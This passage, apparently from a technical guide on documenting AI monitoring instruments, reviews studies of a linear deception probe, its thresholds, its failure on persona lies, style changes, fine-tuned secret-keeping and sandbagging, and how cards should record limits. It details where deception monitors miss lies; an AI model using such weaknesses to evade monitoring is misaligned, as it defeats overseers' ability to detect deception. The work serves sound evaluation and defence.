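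The correction can lower recall only by raising the threshold. The released code must therefore have flagged at least 1% of ordinary responses, and probably more, although Cooney and colleagues don't report the figure. In their rebuilt version, no single threshold gives both the published 96% recall and the published 1% false positive rate. On Roleplaying, the probe misses 26.8% of deceptive responses after the correction, up from 4%, while the AUROC stays the same.

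According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's group had warned that the threshold is very unstable in practice and that a small change, such as using a different layer, can alter recall a great deal. Shire and Kim found the same pattern after model updates, which changed error rates but barely changed the AUROC.

### Deceptive prompts and actual lies

Kumar tested whether probes of this kind respond to the prompt or to the lie. Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters answered 1,000 factual questions, once under an honest system prompt and once under a prompt to give false answers. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the model gave the correct answer anyway. For two of the models, Kumar scored these correct answers separately from the successful lies. The AUROC was at least 0.998 for both groups, so the probes responded to the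 deceptive prompt whether or not the model gave a false answer.

If such a probe flagged every answer written under the deceptive prompt and no others, 29% to 41% of its flags would be on correct answers. That might be acceptable if the probe had detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. But it may only have recognised the type of prompt, which Kumar considers more likely. The Apollo probe's training data can't separate the two explanations either.

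The September stress test covered false statements made in character. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote system prompts for 15 personas that deny established facts. The personas include a flat-earther, a Party member from George Orwell's *1984* and an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. Each of three models answered about 1,500 questions twice, once in persona and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant.

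The rebuilt Apollo probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.862 on these answers. However, every false answer came from a persona prompt and every true one from the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt alone. The researchers therefore reran the probe with both the true and false answers placed after the persona prompt, and its AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than chance. The Apollo probe trained on role-play scenarios had an AUROC of 0.819 on the same test.

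Part of this failure is debatable. A flat-earther's answer is false, but von Klinski and colleagues agree that it isn't a clear example of deception, so a deception probe could reasonably ignore it. The probe's result on another of their tests is harder to excuse. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The two candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On tasks of this type, the AUROC was 0.170, so the probe rated the correct answer as more deceptive in 83% of pairs. It seems to have learned something closer to "the model is not doing what it should" than to "the statement is false".

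Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new linear probe on data that included prompts demanding wrong answers. It scored 0.976 with both answers after the persona prompt and 1.000 on the formatting test. The formatting result is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove that cue, but the persona result suggests that better training pairs would have helped the Apollo probe too.

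### Changes of style

A deceptive prompt can also change the style of an answer, and a probe may learn the style. Kumar added instructions to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, childlike, robotic or sarcastic. Without these instructions, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model size. With them, it fell to an average of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model, which is no better than guessing. Kumar suggests that the larger model follows style instructions more thoroughly and so overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

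Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. Their AUROC averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. This fix is useful because developers can easily generate a few hundred examples in extra styles.

The repair was probably smaller than it looks. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the collapse to 0.485 occurred at layer 27, but the repair experiment used layer 34. At that layer, the probe already averaged 0.921 on the four test styles without any extra styles in its training data. The extra training data therefore account for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983, and the change of layer may explain most of the rest. These results don't support Kumar's conclusion that the collapse was entirely due to narrow training data. The unrepaired probe for the 4-billion-parameter model also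 scored differently in the two experiments, averaging 0.778 in one and 0.916 in the other on the same four styles. Kumar's explanation about layers covers only the larger model.

Nobody in these studies tested the styles on a rebuilt Apollo probe. The probe's training examples are plain one-sentence facts, so it could have the same weakness, but the card should record this as untested.

### One probe or several

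Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should stop looking for a universal deception probe. They wrote a pair of system prompts for each of 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. They then tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe on Gemma-2-9B | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
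| Best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen on the test results | 0.797 |

The gap between the last two rows supports using specialised probes, but choosing the best of 16 probes on the test results would produce some gap by luck. Two checks suggest that the gap isn't all luck. The probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The researchers also generated a new dataset for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the one with Apollo's prompts in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected from random ranking.

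This is reasonable evidence that matching helps, but a matched probe can still be poor. On the part of the honesty benchmark MASK that concerns known facts, Apollo's prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374 and the best matched probe only 0.697. An operator also has to know which type of deception to expect. More varied training data are not a reliable substitute, either. Cooney and colleagues tried some of the data from this study in their own rebuilt probes, and median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so 0.5 is chance.)

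The activations seem to contain the information the probe needs. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test dataset and tested it on the rest, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But the contrast between an honest and a deceptive prompt often gave the probe the wrong direction. With Apollo's prompts, the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged an honest answer about known software faults from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

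Results on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can vary widely between models. The original probe reached an AUROC above 0.96. Natarajan's rebuilt version on Gemma-2-9B reached 0.518. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a different probe, trained on Apollo's role-playing data for Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.606. Both later models are much smaller than the original one, so these results don't refute the published figure, but they are a reason not to assume that it holds for other models.

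All the training contrasts so far come from prompts. Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs of the hidden belief. The rebuilt Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies from the underlying models and 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold accounts for part of the failure. If the false positive rate was still 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe caught only 5% of the lies. Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the failure, because the probe also did little better than chance when the researchers prompted models to keep the secret about gender.

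Spontaneous lies, which the model was not prompted to tell, may be even harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a different detector, which had an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. It separated prompted deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected spontaneous deception. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses (about 4%) were spontaneous. A detector that was perfect on the prompted ones and guessed on the rest would still have an AUROC of 0.96 · 1 + 0.04 · 0.5 = 0.98.

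### The completed card

| Entry | Original probe | Status | Added by later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target property | Strategic deception | Stated | The training labels support only "the system prompt asked for dishonesty" |
| Direction of the score | Higher means more deceptive | Inferred from the threshold rule | None |
| Host model and layer | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct; layer 22 | Model stated, layer inferred | Results on other models come from retrained probes |
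| Intended use | Decision after a flag; role beside other checks | Absent | See the statement below |
| Training data | Simple facts after two opposed system prompts | Stated; number of facts absent | Accounts differ on the wording of the prompts |
| Test data | Role-play, insider trading, sandbagging and others | Stated; counts absent | Personas, MASK, fine-tuned models |
| Training labels | Copied from the system prompt | Stated | Kumar's similar probes scored failed and successful lies alike |
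| Test labels | Labellers, agreement, share of wrong labels | Absent | Smith and colleagues question whether role-play counts as deception |
| AUROC | 0.96 to 0.999 | Stated | 0.862 on personas; 0.438 with both answers after the persona prompt |
| Threshold | Flags 1% of Alpaca responses | Stated | The released code uses another rule |
| Recall at the threshold | 96% on Roleplaying | Stated | 73.2% with the rule as described |
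| False positives on honest answers under pressure | No figure | Absent | Individual false alarms on fiction and a spokesperson's honest answer |
| Confidence intervals and the four counts | No figures | Absent | None |
| Text baseline and steering | No results | Absent | For Kumar's probes, a classifier based on words did little better than chance or worse |
| Known weaknesses | Unstable threshold | Stated | Formatting rules; changes of style for similar probes |
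| Expiry | No date or event | Absent | A new checkpoint needs a new test |

The text baseline is a point in favour of such probes. Kumar reports the gaps between each probe and a classifier that used only word frequencies, which imply that the classifier's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.56. The probes therefore had access to information that word frequencies don't reveal, even if it was only the hidden prompt.

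### Intended and excluded uses

The evidence permits an intended-use statement along these lines:

> This probe ranks responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by how closely their activations resemble those produced when the model is instructed to be dishonest. Researchers may use the ranking to choose which responses to read first, alongside a random sample of the others. They should set a new threshold on their own material and measure the false positive and false negative rates on it.

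This is a modest use, and an operator who can read the system prompt may not need a probe to learn that it contains an instruction to lie. The probe would be more valuable if it detected dishonesty that had another cause. The original results on insider trading and sandbagging give some hope of this, because those scenarios are very different from one-sentence facts. They justify further research on the probe, but given the later failures, they don't justify a broader statement of use.

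The exclusions follow from particular results:

- Do not treat a flag as proof that a statement is false. With both answers after a persona prompt, the rebuilt probe ranked true and false ones slightly worse than chance. Check the facts separately.
- Do not treat a low score as evidence that a model is honest. Rebuilt probes missed most signs of lying in fine-tuned models at the chosen threshold, and no result here covers spontaneous lies.
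- Do not use the probe on fiction, role-play or answers given on behalf of an organisation without first measuring false alarms on that material.
- Do not block responses at the published threshold. The recall and the false positive rate don't belong to the same setting in the rebuilt version.
- Do not rely on it if the system prompt sets an unusual style or format. Test it on honest answers in that style first.
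- Do not rely on it against people who are trying to evade it. Kumar cites earlier work in which specially chosen text, added to the prompt, reduced the recall of similar probes to nearly zero.
- Do not transfer the weights or the error rates to another model or checkpoint.

### What the AUROC alone suggests

An AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 does not imply that the probe finds almost every lie or that it rarely raises a false alarm, as the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* illustrates. A reader who saw only the AUROC would probably have concluded both.

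Suppose an auditor uses the published error rates to predict how the probe will perform on 10,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. The auditor would expect it to catch 96 deceptive responses and flag 99 honest ones, so about half the flags would be correct. With the corrected recall, the probe catches 73 deceptive responses and misses 27, and 42% of its flags are correct. Suppose also that 500 of the honest responses are fiction and that the probe flags 20% of those. The 20% is invented, because none of the studies gives a rate. False alarms then rise to 194, and 27% of flags are correct.

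The probe's AUROC on the original test sets could be as published in all of these cases. The reader's biggest mistake, though a natural one, would have been to take a score of 0.999 for "deception" to mean that the probe detects when the model is lying. Someone who had seen the training-label entry would have known that the examples trained the probe to recognise an instruction, and would have asked for a test with the same prompt before both the true and the false answer. When researchers ran that test in 2026, the AUROC was 0.438.

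## Keeping cards current and checking what they claim

The error rates on a card describe one version of an instrument, tested on one set of examples. If the monitored model, the instrument, the traffic or the labels change, somebody has to repeat part of the validation. Until then, readers need to know which figures are in doubt.

| What changed | Re-test | Wording on the card until then |
|---|---|---|
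| Monitored model | Score the stored harmless and harmful examples on the new version; reset the threshold if necessary | "Measured on version 1. Error rates on version 2 are unknown." |
| Judge model, changed or withdrawn | Have the new judge grade the stored examples that people labelled | "The judge changed on 3 March. Do not compare scores from before and after." |
| Traffic | Label a random sample of the new material and count the errors | "Not tested on Spanish prompts, which began in May." |
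| Labels, after someone finds a fault | Look for the same fault in the rest of the data; recalculate the rates from stored scores | "About 6% of the positive labels are wrong. The true positive rate is between 79% and 85%." |

All of these except the re-test on new traffic reuse material from the original validation. Developers should therefore store the test examples, their labels and the instrument's scores, and state on the card where to find them. They should also keep the old figures on the card with their dates, because earlier reports may depend on them.

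### Probes after a model update

Studies seem to conflict on whether probes still work after a model is updated. Duan found that fine-tuning often lowered AUROC, by an amount that depended heavily on what the probe detects. Across all the updates tested, including quantization, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones with similar wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports much smaller losses for probes trained on four base models and applied unchanged to eight successors. AUROC fell by at most 0.015, even though half the successors had been trained extensively on a stronger model's written reasoning.

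One possible reason is the choice of tokens. Duan's probes read only the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model answers, while the other study averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and final models with little loss when they read the text itself, but less well when they read the position where the model forms its answer. The studies also differ in their models, layers and training data, so this is only a guess. Developers can't assume that a favourable result for one probe applies to another.

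A fixed threshold can start to raise too many false alarms or miss too many true cases, even when the AUROC holds up. In 10 of the 11 failures that Shire and Kim found, the false positive rate rose. In the other, an update of the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to version 0.2, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous level, but the true positive rate also fell, from 74% to 37%. An operator who judged the monitor only by complaints about false alarms would have thought it had improved.

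Developers can often repair a threshold without new labels. They keep 1,000 harmless prompts, score them on the new model, and move the threshold to the point where it again flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim report this result, the repair returned the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The method has three limits:

- The stored prompts have to resemble current traffic. Shire and Kim cite another group's finding that resetting a threshold works only with prompts from the population on which the developers validated it.
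- The prompts have to be harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest score, so ten attacks mislabelled as harmless could push it above most real attacks.
- The repair doesn't show how many attacks the monitor now misses. Developers need labelled attacks for that, but they can reuse the ones from the original test.

Duan suggests a different repair, called realignment. Developers run the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and calculate a map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or got above 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that realignment often leaves the threshold wrong. With one way of fitting the map, the false positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and with another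 it did so in 13. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore still check the threshold.

Duan recommends a re-test after any fine-tuning and a quick spot check after quantization. The 1,000 stored prompts are enough for a spot check. If the monitor flags 150 of them instead of the expected 10, it clearly needs a new threshold. If it flags 15, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, which includes the expected 1%, so the developer needs more prompts to tell whether the rate has changed.

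An update can also change the text that surrounds each prompt. In three of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the new release came with a different default system message or prompt format, and they could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new weights. A probe's card should record the prompt format as well as the checkpoint.

### Changed judges, new traffic and corrected labels

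A provider can change a judge without changing its name, as Jigsaw did with Perspective's toxicity classifier. The judge in the earlier example had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it flagged 12% of transcripts when about 9.3% were deceptive. If an update raises those rates to 90% and 10%, the judge will flag about 17.5% of the same transcripts. A reader who didn't know about the update might conclude that deception had become much more common.

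If the provider announces a shutdown date, developers should run the old judge and its replacement on the same texts before then. After the shutdown, they can still run the new judge on the stored texts, but nobody can repeat the old judge's test. Chehbouni and colleagues ask users of a proprietary judge whether they offer an open-source alternative. Users can keep a copy of an open model's weights, and no provider can change or withdraw that copy.

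New traffic is harder to notice because nobody announces it. A change in the share of flagged prompts is a useful warning. If a monitor has flagged 1% of prompts for months and then flags 1.4%, there may be more attacks or more false alarms. Reading 50 random flags from before the change and 50 from after it helps to tell which. But a steady share doesn't prove that the traffic is the same, since the monitor may miss every attack in a language it wasn't trained on. Developers should also track the languages, lengths and formats of the prompts, and test the monitor on any new kind that becomes common.

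Correcting test labels doesn't require running the instrument again, because its scores stay the same. Suppose a monitor flagged 400 of 500 transcripts labelled deceptive, and an audit then estimates that 30 of the 500 are honest, without identifying all of them. If the monitor flagged all 30, its true positive rate is 370 of 470, or 79%. If it flagged none, the rate is 400 of 470, or 85%. The card can give this range until someone identifies the 30 transcripts. If the training labels have the same errors, the developers also have to retrain the instrument and test it again.

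### How developers fill in model cards

No one has measured how developers complete instrument cards, but several groups have studied model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads. The table shows the share of cards with each section.

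| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they built the model and left out how well it worked. Reporting was probably worse than the table suggests, because Liang and colleagues detected sections by keywords and did not judge their quality. They found performance results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, although they analyzed sentences and could have missed results in tables.

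Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers then compared how downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after with the change for 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the first batch of 26 models, about the same as for the comparison group. For the second batch of 16, they rose by 29%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 48%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within the three weeks after both uploads. The evidence that cards increase downloads is therefore weak, and downloads don't measure whether people chose more suitable models.

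Prompting developers to document their models can broaden what they write without making it more accurate. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside the developer's code, explains each section and warns about empty ones. They gave 16 people an incomplete card with three planted contradictions between the card and the code. Three of the eight people with the tool added ethical considerations, while none of the eight without it did. But the group with the tool fixed 9 of its 24 contradictions, about the same as the other group's 10, and nobody fixed all three. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task and did not know that the card contained errors, so they might have done better if told to check it.

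Even complete cards can be hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face models. Usage information appeared under 97 names and evaluation information under 52. The paper also notes that developers rarely update documentation after major model changes.

Reports of benchmark results have similar gaps. Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to 5,816 models and 101,843 results. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark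 pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare them with.

The median benchmark had only 3 of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). This figure may understate how much the developers documented. The site had collected detailed cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so some of the missing information may be in papers that its software had not processed.

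### Objections to cards

Documentation is thin partly because of the effort it takes. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation needs dedicated staff, the information is scattered among teams, and developers face several competing templates. Writing the card is the smaller part of the work. The Hugging Face employee needed about 40 minutes per card, whereas reading 1,000 transcripts at five minutes each takes 83 hours. But developers need error rates to use an instrument responsibly, whether or not they write a card. Those who haven't measured them can quickly write "not measured" on the card.

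Software can also write parts of a card. Model-training tools automatically generated 85% of the environmental impact sections in Liang's sample. Similarly, a test script could fill in the checkpoint, layer, threshold, counts and date on a probe's card. The author would still have to define the target property and decide which uses to exclude.

A second objection is that developers will write cards as marketing. If a good card does increase downloads, they have a reason to make it flattering, and cards aren't peer reviewed. Even a limitations section can serve mostly to protect the developer. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", which doesn't help a reader estimate how often the model fails. An instrument card is less useful as an advertisement if it has to include the four counts, the worst result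 for any important group and the known failures. A developer can still choose an easy test set, so an outside test on different data is the best safeguard.

Developers may also fill in every field without providing evidence. Bhat and colleagues quote the ethics section of one company's card, where the company reports trying to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data but doesn't discuss this further. A check for empty fields would accept this answer. Automated scoring has a similar weakness. Mamirov's group had three language models vote on whether each item was detailed, only mentioned or absent, which measures how much developers wrote, not whether it was true. It would be better to require every number on a card to link to a file with the labels and scores behind it, so that readers can recalculate it.

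The hardest objection to answer is that a full account of a monitor's weaknesses would help the people being monitored evade it. It might also help AI systems do so, since published cards can enter the training data of later models. Keeping the details secret is reasonable, but attackers can still find weaknesses by trial and error, and legitimate users may rely on the monitor in situations where it doesn't work. One compromise is to write two versions of the card.

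| Entry | Public version | Restricted version for auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Target property, intended use, expiry | Complete | Complete |
| False positives | Rates and counts for each main group of users | The same, with the flagged examples |
| Missed attacks | Overall rate, number of cases and date of the test | Rates and examples for each kind of attack |
| Known weaknesses | Whether any serious ones remain open | Full descriptions and progress on repairs |
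| Threshold | The rule for choosing it | The value, with the labels and scores |

The public version should name the auditors and state whether they reproduced its figures. Otherwise, readers have to trust the developer about the part they can't see. Operators who depend on the monitor may also need the restricted version, under a confidentiality agreement.

### Judging someone else's card

A reviewer can do most of the following in an hour, and may be able to stop after the first or second step.

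1. Compare the version and expiry entries with the system in use. If the monitored model or the judge has changed since the test, treat the results as history and ask for a new test.
2. Read the target property and the label origin together. If the developers copied the labels from a prompt or another generating condition, ask how the instrument performed on examples where that condition and the target property disagree.
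3. Compare the intended use with the decision at hand. Evidence that a tool ranks transcripts well is not enough if a flag will block a user.
4. Recalculate the error rates from the four counts, with confidence intervals, and then the share of flags that would be right at the reviewer's own base rate.
5. Look for the worst result and the smallest sample among the groups that matter. Check that the developers chose the threshold and the layer without using the test data.
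6. Read about 20 test examples from each class, if they are available, and see whether the labels fit the written definition.

The fourth step often changes a reader's impression the most. Suppose a card for a deception monitor reports that 96% of the monitor's flags were correct. The monitor flagged 48 of 50 deceptive transcripts and 2 of 400 honest ones. The claim is accurate for the test set, where one transcript in nine was deceptive. The false positive rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.14% to 1.8%. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive on the reviewer's service, the share of correct flags falls to 16%, with a range of 5% to 41% across that interval.

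Simple arithmetic can also reveal mistakes. If a card reports a true positive rate of 83.3% on 50 deceptive transcripts, the two figures can't both be right, because 41 correct flags would give 82% and 42 would give 84%. The developers may have dropped some examples or used a different test set.

The most serious omission from a card is usually the origin of the labels, because without it a reader can't tell what the error rates refer to. For a monitor that blocks users, a missing false positive rate is nearly as serious. If a probe's card doesn't name the checkpoint, the reader can't tell whether any of the card's figures apply to the current model. Missing confidence intervals matter less if the card gives the counts, because the reader can use those to calculate the intervals. A missing licence or training schedule is inconvenient but hardly affects how far to trust a flag.
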